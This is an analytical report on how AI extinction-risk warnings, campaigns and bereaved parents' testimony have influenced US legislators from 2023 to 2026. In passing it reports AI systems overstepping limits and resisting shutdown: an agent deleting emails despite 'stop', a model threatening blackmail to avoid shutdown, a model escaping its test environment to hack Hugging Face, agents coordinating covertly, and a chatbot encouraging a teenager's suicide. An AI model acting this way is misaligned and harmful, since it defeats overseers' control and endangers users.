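When ControlAI asked the legislators for public support, one in three gave it, acknowledging the concern that AI could cause human extinction and calling for regulation of the most advanced systems. People had told the group at the outset that no legislator would put their name to such strong wording. The result disproves that prediction, even without a control group.

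García Martínez's account is poor evidence about why the legislators agreed. She was reporting on her own campaign. She first looked for legislators who were interested in AI, and those who later accepted an unsolicited invitation had also chosen to come. Some would probably have signed after any polite briefing, or without one. Neither of the two openings she compares, the bare claim and the list of names, includes a number, so her account can't show whether "10%" would have worked better or worse than either.

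ControlAI could have tested this by choosing the opening at random, but 70 meetings would have been too few to detect anything except a large effect. With 35 legislators in each group and about a third of them signing, the standard error of the difference would be

√(2 × ⅓ × ⅔ ÷ 35) ≈ 11 percentage points,

so a gap of less than about 22 points could easily be due to chance.

Supporting a statement also commits a legislator to much less than voting for ControlAI's full programme. García Martínez, who posted the essay on the forum LessWrong as leticiagarcia (2025), told readers there that the group wants an independent regulator, licences for anyone training a model with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and powers to prohibit the development of superintelligence. She also said legislators' own backgrounds, such as experience of writing regulation, had mattered more than their party. Party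 might matter more if a bill with real downsides came to a vote.

A reader objected that if a campaign group can sway legislators so easily by frightening them, lobbyists with something to offer can surely do better. Another asked why extinction from AI should take priority over asteroids or weapons of mass destruction. To rank these dangers, a legislator needs at least a rough idea of how likely each one is, which a list of names doesn't provide.

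Campaigners have since made much the same pitch to Congress. *Congressional Briefing Printouts* (Torres, 2026) includes a four-page handout for congressional offices, made with material from the campaign groups ControlAI and PauseAI. The handout covers who is warning about AI, how fast it is improving, how systems have already misbehaved and what Congress can do. A one-page crib sheet for the campaigner contains memorable phrases, answers to common objections, and advice drawn from more than 140 congressional briefings.

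### A forecast in the form of a story

*AI 2027*, which a small group of forecasters published in April 2025, presents its prediction as a story. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI the year before and had refused to promise not to criticise the company, at the risk of losing his shares. The story follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, month by month as its AI systems take over the work of AI research. China steals one of the models, and the American government has to choose between racing on and slowing down. In one of the two endings the AI systems kill nearly everyone, and in the other people keep enough control to prevent that.

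Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in a May 2025 interview that he had read "AI 2027". When Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI development if the technology seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. He hoped the Pope would provide moral leadership on the subject. Vance came away from the story thinking at least as much about the race against China as about the danger of losing control. The story includes both, and a writer can't control which one a reader will act on.

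The interview shows that Vance paid attention and may have changed his beliefs somewhat, but it doesn't show that he made any decision as a result. He had also worked in venture capital and knew people in the industry, so he may have held these views before he read the text.

A detailed story can also make a forecast seem more certain than it is. If a plot has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of happening given the ones before, the chance of the whole plot is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. AI 2027 presented 2027 as a plausible date rather than a certain one, but its title names only that year. Ng's calculation shows the opposite danger. Multiplying the steps makes any particular story look very unlikely, even if the total chance of disaster by all routes is substantial.

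### "10 to 20%" on Capitol Hill

Members of Congress raised AI risk themselves in the spring of 2026. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) describes a roundtable on AI and American power that a subcommittee of the House Oversight Committee held on 16 April. Several members were worried about Mythos, an AI model that Anthropic had released only to selected customers because it could apparently hack into banks and government agencies. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether any panelist thought the AI race might amount to "engineering our own destruction".

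Robert Atkinson, who founded the think tank where Omaar works, replied, "I don't think it's going to kill us", and then urged the government to fund research on AI safety. His answer could fit a risk of 1% or 30%, and the account doesn't mention anyone asking him which he meant. Another witness, former Pentagon official Mark Beall, warned that the country could lose its lead in AI if Congress failed to act on national security. The members' other questions were mostly about things that had already happened or soon could, such as federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots, or people using AI to put someone's likeness into pornography.

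Senator Bernie Sanders quoted Hinton's figure of 10 to 20% when he introduced a public panel at the Capitol on 29 April, then asked the panellists whether Hinton was exaggerating (transcript, *The Existential Threat of AI and the Need for International Cooperation*). The event was not a committee hearing. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026) describes a livestream of about 75 minutes with two researchers from North American universities and two from China, who joined online.

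The physicist Max Tegmark said Hinton was "sugar coating it" and that the risk was probably much higher than 20%. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, put the risk above 50% and added that Hinton's own view was closer to a coin flip before he adjusted it for what other experts think. Sanders replied, "That is very comforting." Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, agreed that there was a danger but gave no figure. According to Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, he said science had no practical way yet to keep superintelligence safe.

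These figures estimate different things. Hinton's was for AI wiping out humanity, with no conditions. Tegmark's was for the end of "civilization as we know it" if AI development went ahead unregulated, and Krueger's assumed the world would do nothing. Nobody on the panel pointed this out. Krueger also said that surveys showed most AI experts putting the risk of extinction or something equally bad at 10% or more. The large 2023 survey supports that only for its question about losing control of AI. The median answer to its broader question was 5%.

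Sanders next asked about international cooperation, and then asked Krueger and Zeng to explain to the audience how AI could escape human control: "How does that happen?" García Martínez expects nearly the same question when she mentions extinction without preparation, but Sanders asked it after several percentages had been given. The panellists answered with mechanisms and anecdotes. Krueger told of a researcher at Meta who asked an AI to tidy an inbox and watched it delete all the emails while she typed "stop". Tegmark described an experiment in which an AI learned that a company's chief executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and threatened to tell his wife.

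The panel is weak evidence on whether the 10 to 20% figure persuades people, because Sanders was already convinced. He used the figure to open the discussion and to show that others shared his alarm. His critics concentrated on his guests rather than on the risk. Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026) reports that the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the investor Marc Andreessen had attacked him for including scientists from China. A Washington Post editorial called his hopes of cooperation a dangerous fantasy.

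Sanders also said that there had been "no serious discussion" of the existential threat in the Senate. Schumer had devoted a two-hour forum to it in 2023 and opened by asking for everyone's p(doom). But the forum was private, and only two senators besides its four hosts attended any of it. If a senator as interested in the subject as Sanders didn't know about the discussion or didn't consider it serious, the numbers it produced cannot have spread widely.

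### Whether to lead with extinction

Many people who favour regulating AI think campaigners should talk about present harms rather than extinction. Ng argued in 2023 that Congress and the White House have limited time for AI, and that discussing extinction takes time away from unsafe products. Haven thought that laws on present harms would prepare the government for later ones, because the same testing and reporting rules would reveal new dangers. Campaigners also have reason to hesitate to raise extinction because existential risk came last in polling on messages that might mobilise the public.

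Talk of extinction can also make people feel helpless. Some legislators told García Martínez that if governments could not even get videos of suicides off the internet, they had no hope of managing something as powerful as AI. She replies that this difficulty is the reason to act before companies release the technology. Legislators may accept her argument and still prefer to work on problems they know how to solve.

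Hoes and Gilardi found that people who read about existential risk became no less worried about current harms. This gives campaigners a good answer to the charge that they distract the public from those harms. It doesn't settle whether they distract Congress, where committee time given to one issue is not available for others.

Bengio accepts that governments can usually wait for a technology to do some damage before writing rules, but says this fails if the first serious accident is irreversible. A law that covers only present harms may also leave the training of dangerous systems unregulated. If a campaigner asks for licensing of the most advanced models without mentioning catastrophe, a legislator will reasonably wonder why ordinary product rules are not enough.

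Omaar's comparison with the particle collider is weaker than it looks, because the heads of the companies building AI had signed a warning about extinction. One of Haven's examples has also dated badly. In 2023 she said there was too little evidence for Congress to make a machine that finds and attacks weaknesses in critical infrastructure its main concern, but by April 2026 members of the House were asking about Mythos. Legislators did not need a probability of extinction to take this danger seriously, and campaigners could present it as a recent step towards the larger one they feared.

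## The September 2026 extinction warnings and the response of Congress

On the evening of 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years on pretraining, the stage at which a company builds a model's basic abilities, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", according to Hopkins' *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (2026). He wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He had been at Anthropic for only four months and gave up his equity when he left, according to Solender's *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026).

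Within hours, Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, 2026). He put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10 per cent within the next decade" (Reuters, *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn*, 2026). Two other Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, backed Coxon's account.

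Congress reacted to these posts in a way it had not reacted to earlier warnings, although the posts contained almost nothing new. Researchers had resigned over safety before, and Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20% had been public for years. Comparing this warning with the earlier ones is about as close as anyone can get to an experiment on what influences legislators. Several things had changed at once, which makes it a poor experiment, but it does rule out some explanations.

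### Three weeks in September

By 9 September Coxon's post had drawn 104 million views. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked for a special session of Congress on AI. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, sent OpenAI 16 questions about July's Hugging Face hack. OpenAI emailed congressional offices the same day, urging them to pass safety legislation. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, published a plan that included building global standards "even if that means slowing the advancement of model capabilities" (LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*).

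On 10 September, Ashley Gold of Semafor reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026) that senators from both parties might introduce a bill as early as the following week. President Trump said the same day that he had no concerns about AI causing human extinction. By 11 September, dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, had called for urgent action. But Gold reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026) that senators were already disagreeing about how far the bill should go.

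Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, told CNN on September 13th that Congress should "not smother American innovation". Trump called the danger a "hoax" the next day. On the 15th Johnson said that fears of AI wiping out humanity were overstated, that companies "can self-police", and that a moratorium would end the country's lead over China. After their policy lunch that day, several Republican senators said they had not discussed AI regulation in any depth, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

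By 16 September, six days after the report that a bill was imminent, the window for action before the November elections was "essentially shut", according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). The House was about to leave for six weeks. On 29 September, the senators leading the talks said negotiations were at a standstill, and AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

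### What had changed since the earlier warnings

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares Coxon's post with earlier ones. Jan Leike, who resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and his post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026 warning that "the world is in peril", and his post drew about a million views in two days. Coxon's post drew roughly 16 times as many views as Leike's and 100 times as many as Sharma's, though one person can account for several views and the three counts cover different lengths of time.

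In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter in which they asked the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" the development of AI. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic.

| Warning | Views | Percentage that the press quoted | Speaker left the company | After the July hack | After opinion turned against data centres |
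|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, from 2023 | No count | 10–20% | Yes | No | No |
| Leike, May 2024 | 6.1 million | None | Yes | No | No |
| Sharma, February 2026 | About 1 million in 48 hours | None | Yes | No | As it turned |
| Employees' letter, July 2026 | No count | None | No | Yes | Yes |
| Coxon, with Hubinger's reply, September 2026 | Over 100 million within days | Over 10% (Hubinger) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

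Hinton's case shows that a double-digit percentage and a resignation are not enough to cause an alarm like September's. The letter shows that the hack and the mood of that summer were not enough either. Only Coxon's warning combined all four, so the comparison can't show which of them were necessary.

The percentage was probably not the main cause. It appeared in a colleague's reply, while Coxon's own post drew the 100 million views. The lines reporters quoted from his post contain a deadline but no probability.

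Coxon's resignation was a costly signal, an act that people believe because the person gives something up to do it. A researcher who thought the danger was invented would have little reason to give up a job and shares over it. But more senior people had already resigned for similar reasons, and it is unclear whether Coxon gave up more than they did, since four months is a short time to earn shares. The resignation is also evidence only that Coxon was sincere, and sincere people can be wrong about the size of a risk.

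The support of his colleagues was more unusual. A company can usually dismiss someone who has just left as disgruntled or badly informed, but Anthropic could hardly do that when its head of alignment science, who still worked there, said that Coxon was right. Agreement among insiders doesn't fully explain the alarm, though, because a letter from 1,100 of them caused less of it than four researchers on X. The wording may explain the difference. A text that a thousand employees can sign has to be mild, and a legislator could easily mistake a request for tools to pace development for a request for research funding, but would be less likely to misread "kill all humans."

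The July hack gave legislators an event to connect with the warning. Settra (2026) describes in *The Framework Podcast* how OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol escaped the company's closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Other reports described OpenAI's agents using public websites to communicate and coordinate with one another. Sharma had no such event to point to in February. This explanation also fits the focus groups in which the story of the hack seemed to have more effect than warnings from company heads.

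Lichtenberg puts more weight on anger over data centres, the buildings full of chips that AI runs on. Three organisations that track opinion found that majorities turned against data centres in February and March 2026. By September, 64% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey did not think building them rapidly was a good thing, and 77% were worried about electricity prices. The governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, who had once welcomed the industry, had moved to pause or restrict construction. Voters who already resent an industry may be more willing to believe the worst about its products, and politicians have less to lose by criticising it. Anger over data centres can't be the whole explanation, because the employees' letter came out the same summer.

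### Cascades

Some of the difference in reach may have been luck. Lichtenberg cites the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who described the availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and then repeat it to others. This can happen whether or not the claim is true.

An information cascade is a related process in which people copy one another for sensible reasons. Suppose each legislator forms a private opinion about whether a warning deserves action, and such opinions are right 60% of the time. The first two legislators to speak both say that it does. A third privately thinks it doesn't, but she has to weigh her opinion against theirs. If she would otherwise think the two answers equally likely, the odds that the warning deserves action are

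(0.6 ÷ 0.4) × (0.6 ÷ 0.4) × (0.4 ÷ 0.6) = 1.5 to 1,

which is a 60% chance, so she joins them. Every legislator after her faces the same calculation. Fifty calls for action could then contain no more information than the first two.

Legislators can read the post and call an expert, so this model understates how much they think. They also speak up for reasons unrelated to their beliefs, especially two months before an election. Still, the model gives a good reason not to treat dozens of statements in three days as dozens of independent judgements. Cascades also explain how posts with such similar messages could differ a hundredfold in reach, because small accidents of timing decide which one spreads widely. The weakness of this explanation is that it would fit almost any post that spread.

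### How legislators took the warning

Rozen reported for Reuters on 10 September that the reaction was broader than after earlier warnings from AI company staff, and included legislators who seldom take part in debates about AI. Patty Murray, the top Democrat on the Senate committee that allocates funding, called for new rules, as did possible presidential candidates such as Chris Murphy and Mark Kelly. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, called the risk "scary as hell".

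None of the legislators quoted in Rozen's and Solender's accounts of that week mentions Hubinger's 10%. Both reporters quote his phrase "could kill all humans" but omit the percentage. Members of Congress may well have seen it elsewhere, and a number can influence someone who never repeats it. But if the figure had been what alarmed them, at least some of them would probably have mentioned it.

Hawley and the Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders to ask for a vote on their bill to test advanced AI. They argued that recent hacks by "rogue AI agent swarms" had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage such agents could do, as Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. An event like this is easier to use in an argument than a probability because a colleague who doubts it can check whether it happened.

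For one legislator, the extremity of the warning counted against it. A Democrat who held the party's top seat on a committee told Solender anonymously, "I think he's wrong", and added that people who bring such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. This is a reasonable way to treat an unfamiliar expert. Suppose a legislator thinks that 80% of the experts who visit her are reliable. She believes a reliable one would put the risk of extinction at 10% or more only one time in 20, while an unreliable one would do so half the time. Once she hears such a figure, the probability that the visitor is reliable falls from 80% to

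(0.8 × 0.05) ÷ (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.5) ≈ 29%.

Her conclusion depends on the "one time in 20", a belief about experts that she could correct. In surveys, AI researchers commonly give double-digit estimates. A campaigner who expects this reaction might do better to begin with the surveys than with a single alarming figure.

The same anonymous Democrat supported a select committee on AI, a temporary panel devoted to one subject, because it "would be a waste" for their own staff to study AI at length when a panel could do it for them. Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona had proposed such a committee publicly, and Representative Ted Lieu of California had done so privately. A legislator can thus support one of the month's main proposals while thinking the warning behind it is mistaken.

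Trump found the companies' behaviour suspicious. In his post of 14 September he asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. People usually trust testimony more when it goes against the witness's interests, but Trump seems to have concluded that such odd behaviour must be a trick, and he called it a "sick conspiracy". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Thom Tillis, a Republican senator who was retiring and so faced no more primaries, rejected the word "hoax", but even he wanted the industry to take the lead in writing the rules.

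Some British legislators had put a milder suspicion to campaigners the year before, that companies talk up the danger to make their products look powerful and attract investors. This theory doesn't fit Coxon well, since he had just given up his shares. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported on 15 September that company heads were calling for regulation, and the theory is easier to apply to them.

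### Bills that were older than the warning

The best evidence that the warnings influenced legislation comes from people involved in the Senate talks between Cruz, the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republican majority leader, John Thune. LaCasse reports that they told Semafor Coxon's resignation had largely motivated the bill.

The bill was already planned when Coxon resigned, so his resignation can at most have made it more urgent. On 30 July Klobuchar said that she and Thune would advance a bill "immediately" after the August recess (Whitford, 2026, *US AI bill on horizon with Senate leader as cosponsor*). Thune told Reuters at about the same time that he had been working on it "for quite a while". Coxon resigned just as Congress was due to take it up. People trying to pass a bill also have a reason to connect it with the biggest news of the week.

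The urgency soon faded. On 29 September, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that there would be no committee action before the election. Cruz said he was frustrated and that any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session, between the election and the start of the new Congress in January.

Two obstacles were how strict the law should be and whether it should override state laws. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, opposed overriding them with a weak federal standard. Both parties had held these positions before Hubinger wrote anything, although the size of the risk is relevant to both questions, because a strict law makes more sense if catastrophe is likely. Disagreements with Anthropic also put an agreement between the three senators on hold at one point, according to a report by Punchbowl, a Washington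 news service, that Newsquawk relayed.

Other bills have similar histories. Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced theirs days after the July hack. It would require a "kill switch" in powerful models. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill that would block state laws on AI development. According to LawAI, Lori Trahan of Massachusetts finally agreed, and wrote that the announcement of what Anthropic's Mythos model could do in cyberattacks had moved her to support it. She may have had other motives, but she cited an event, and the timing of Lieu and Moran's bill suggests that an event prompted it too.

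| Measure | Under way before 8 September? | Main provision | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thune–Klobuchar–Cruz bill | Yes | "Commonsense guardrails"; text unpublished | Talks stalled on 29 September; committee vote possible only after the election |
| Obernolte–Trahan bill | Yes | Developers publish safety frameworks; three-year override of state laws on AI development | Introduced, but short of support in mid-September |
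| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Yes | Energy Department tests advanced AI, including for loss of control | Introduced; sponsors asking for a vote in mid-September |
| Lieu–Moran bill | Yes | Kill switch; Homeland Security can order shutdowns | Introduced; Lieu seeking support in mid-September |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders announced it that week | Ban on superintelligence, pause on advanced AI | Introduced in September; not law; Sanders still pressing for a ban in early December |
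| White House accord | The White House already had a voluntary framework | Companies' own controls, with audits | Signed on 29 September; voluntary |

John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, added a kill switch bill in mid-September. But senators were saying none of the bills would advance, according to Stanciuc's *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (2026).

The one measure Congress could plausibly have passed before the election concerned the electricity costs of AI, and News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) called even that "relatively toothless". Johnson had also planned a House vote on a narrow data centre bill. Electricity costs may have got further than extinction because tens of millions of voters pay electricity bills and notice when they rise.

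Senator Bernie Sanders and the Texas Democrat Greg Casar went furthest. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). In November Casar said a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress. In early December Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech and again asked for a pause and a ban, Newsweek reported in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026). He had been quoting Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20% since at least April, so Hubinger's figure added little to what he already believed.

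Three months may be too short a time to judge. Solender points out that Congress passed several large bipartisan laws after the pandemic and the January 2021 attack on the Capitol. The infrastructure law passed ten months after the attack, and the semiconductor law more than eight months after that. The gun safety law he also mentions passed much faster, about a month after a gunman killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Voters were already grieving over those deaths, whereas nobody had died in the Hugging Face hack.

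### The accord at the White House

The clearest result of the warnings was a White House lunch on 29 September for the heads of AI companies. Johnson had said on 15 September that he and Trump were "summoning" them. Shortly before the lunch, OpenAI had postponed its GPT-6.1 Astra model over safety concerns (The News International's *Tech CEOs meet Trump as AI slowdown calls intensify*, 2026), though a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was in public use by early December.

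Six companies signed an accord with Trump promising internal controls, independent audits, oversight by their boards and protections against unauthorised access by their systems, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety and backed a rapid expansion of data centres at the same event (The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

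The accord was a decision of a kind, and the companies might not have taken part without the alarm of early September. But it closely resembles the self-policing that Johnson had recommended two weeks earlier, and the White House had already shared a voluntary security framework with some of the companies in August. Trump signed the accord fifteen days after calling the danger a hoax, and there is no sign that he had changed his mind. A politician who thinks a fear is groundless can still want to be seen responding to it, and a voluntary agreement is an easy way to do that.

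The companies' own calls for regulation may have made this outcome more likely. Johnson answered that if the companies wanted to slow down, they should. The usual reply is that no company can safely slow down alone while its rivals carry on. Some of the companies were asking for a law that binds everyone for that reason, and an accord without penalties doesn't solve the problem.

### If Hubinger had said 1%

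Even a 1% chance of extinction within ten years would have been an extraordinary claim for a company's head of alignment science to make about its products. With a world population of eight billion, that is 80 million expected deaths, compared with 800 million at 10%.

Much of what followed probably didn't depend on Hubinger's figure. Coxon's post didn't include it and would have spread regardless. Hawley asked about a hack that had taken place, and the Senate bill was already under way. Trump and Johnson dismissed a warning that put the risk at 10%, and would have had no reason to accept one that put it at 1%.

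The anonymous Democrat might have taken a lower figure more seriously. Suppose, in the earlier example, that reliable and unreliable experts are equally likely to say "1%". Hearing "1%" would then leave the legislator's confidence in the expert at 80%, while hearing "10%" would cut it to 29%. The higher figure could still alarm her more. If she believes reliable experts completely and ignores the others, her own estimate of the risk would be 0.8% (80% of 1%) after hearing "1%" and 2.9% (29% of 10%) after hearing "10%". An extreme estimate can therefore damage the speaker's credibility and still raise the listener's own estimate, but a campaigner who needs a second meeting may care more about credibility.

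A low figure could also have reassured people, as the experts' 5% may have done in the AI Impacts polls. If a leading insider had said "1%", the headline might have been about experts playing down the danger.

The figure should matter more for some bills than for others, because the more a safeguard sacrifices, the likelier the disaster must be to justify it. A testing programme or a kill switch would sacrifice little compared with the loss of everyone alive, so the probability needed to justify either is probably far below 1%, and the two figures lead to the same vote. A ban on superintelligence would sacrifice much more, including any cures and economic growth the technology might have brought. The probability needed to justify a ban could lie between 1% and 10%, depending on how one values those benefits and whether the ban would work in other countries. Hubinger's figure should therefore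 have mattered most to undecided members considering the Sanders–Casar bill, but neither Rozen nor Solender quotes anyone weighing it in that way.

Researchers could test part of this directly. If they emailed 7,300 state legislative offices, as Schiff and Schiff did, and randomly quoted an insider's estimate as 1% in half the emails and 10% in the other half, they could compare how many offices responded. If about 5% did, the standard error of the difference would be

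√(2 × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 3,650) ≈ 0.5 percentage points,

so they could detect a gap of roughly one point. That would show whether the size of the number affects attention. To learn whether it affects support for a law, they would have to ask the offices about a particular bill, and preferably one as costly as a ban.

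## Laws on chatbot harm to children compared with laws on catastrophic risk

On 16 September 2025, a year before the extinction warnings, three parents told a Senate subcommittee how chatbots had harmed their sons, two of whom had died. Around the same time, legislators in California and New York were passing laws against AI catastrophes that had not happened. Comparing laws on chatbot harm to children with laws on catastrophic risk is an imperfect way to find out whether stories achieve more than forecasts, because the subjects differ in much more than the evidence.

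### Three parents in the Senate

Megan Garcia's son Sewell Setzer took his own life in February 2024, aged 14, after months in a romantic and sexual relationship with a chatbot on Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters. Matthew Raine's son Adam died in April 2025, aged 16. Adam had first used ChatGPT for homework, and his father testified that it became a "suicide coach" and discouraged Adam from letting his family see a sign of his plans. A mother from Texas, testifying as Jane Doe, said that her son had begun to cut himself after talking to Character.AI's chatbots and was in residential treatment. When she sued, the company forced the case into private arbitration, citing a contract that her son had supposedly accepted at 15 and that capped the company's liability at $100.

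In the transcript of the Senate Judiciary Committee's hearing *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025), Senator Richard Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, recalled that the whole committee, from the most conservative member to the most liberal, had earlier voted together on protecting children online. He said this was because real people had told them about their family tragedies, and "what was an issue far away came close to home".

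Witnesses and senators used numbers too. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a non-profit that rates media for children, said three in four teenagers were using AI companions, which are chatbots that act as a friend or partner. He also said only 37% of parents knew their children used AI. In his group's tests of Meta's chatbot, only about one in five conversations with obvious references to suicide triggered appropriate help. Raine said ChatGPT had mentioned suicide to his son 1,275 times. These figures measure how many children use chatbots, how often a product fails a test and what happened in one case, but none is a rate of harm, such as the number of users per million who hurt themselves because of a chatbot.

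The Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into seven companies five days before the hearing. Just before the parents testified, OpenAI announced new protections for teenagers, including efforts to detect users' ages and "blackout hours" that parents could set, according to FOX 13's *Parents testify before Congress about the danger of artificial intelligence*. Semafor's *Uncommon bonds* links the announcement to the Raines' lawsuit and suggests that companies may have hoped to ward off federal rules. In late October Character.AI said it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. This was a much more costly change than any law had yet required, but it can't be attributed to the testimony alone, because lawsuits, the inquiry and bad publicity had all come within weeks of one another.

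### California's SB 243

The testimony in Washington can't explain SB 243, the best-known chatbot law, because California's legislature had passed it the week before. State senator Steve Padilla introduced the bill in January 2025, three months after Garcia's lawsuit made her son's death national news. Garcia held a press conference with Padilla and testified at several hearings in Sacramento. After Adam Raine's death became public in August, Padilla wrote to every member of the legislature about it, according to his office's *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*.

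Most of the evidence members had was about individual cases. A floor analysis by the California Legislature (2025) describes Setzer's last messages at length and gives shorter accounts of a Texas teenager, a Belgian father who died after talking to a chatbot about the climate, and Raine. It also reports that Character.AI has over 20 million users, who average about two hours a day on it, but does not estimate how many of them come to harm.

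The Senate had passed an earlier version by 28 votes to 5. In September it passed the final one by 33 to 3, and the Assembly passed it by 59 to 1. A second death, Raine's, had made the problem more vivid and may have won over some of the doubters, but companies still got much of what they wanted. Amendments of 4 September, nine days after the New York Times reported his death, weakened the bill. They replaced outside audits with self-reporting, exempted many video games and smart speakers, and removed some of the reminders that users are talking to a machine. The Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, withdrew its support and called what was left "little more than value signaling".

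Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 13 October. The law, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), mentions no case and has no section of findings. It requires anyone who runs a companion chatbot to have a protocol for preventing conversations that encourage suicide and to refer users who mention it to a crisis service. Users known to be minors must get a reminder every three hours that the chatbot isn't human. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

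Newsom rejected a stricter bill on the same day. AB 1064 would have kept children from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm or similar dangers. Newsom wrote that the bill might lead to a total ban on minors using such products.

### The GUARD Act

Senator Josh Hawley, who had chaired the hearing, circulated a draft bill within a month, according to Axios' *Hawley circulating draft AI chatbot bill* (2025). The U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2025) would ban AI companions for everyone under 18, require all chatbot users to prove their age, and impose fines of up to $100,000. The bill opens with congressional findings that chatbots can manipulate children and expose them to risks such as grooming, addiction and self-harm. The findings don't name any child or give a rate for these harms.

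The stories appeared around the bill instead. Bereaved parents stood with Hawley when he introduced it, and he said that over 70% of American children were using "these AI products" (Senator Josh Hawley's office, *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues*, 2025). Torney's similar figure was for teenagers. Parents wrote to committee leaders before the vote, and Hawley read out families' testimonials at the meeting. The Senate Judiciary Committee then approved the bill 22–0 in late April 2026, according to Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school. Fox News' *Mother pushes for online safety after son dies by suicide* says that the testimony drove this vote. It may have, but the parents' presence would also have made it unusually awkward to oppose the bill.

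The GUARD Act had unanimous support in committee but was still waiting for a vote of the full Senate in late June, when the House passed a milder package by 267 votes to 117. Its main rule on chatbots requires them to disclose that they are AI, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). Several senators called the package "toothless", and in August a Senate committee advanced four bills of its own (Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*). Mollenkamp (2026), in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, reports that by mid-November Hawley and Durbin were trying to use the annual defence bill to pass a different measure, which would let victims of child sexual exploitation sue online platforms.

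### Catastrophe laws without a victim

California's first attempt at a law on catastrophic risk was stricter than those that followed. SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, covered models that cost over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. They could not have released a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of "critical harm", which included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The bill's findings included a statement that future AI might help people create weapons of mass destruction, but no estimate of how likely that was. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it.

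Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill covered only the largest models, ignored whether a system was used in a risky setting, and was not based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI can do. He was asking for better evidence, but he did not ask for a probability estimate.

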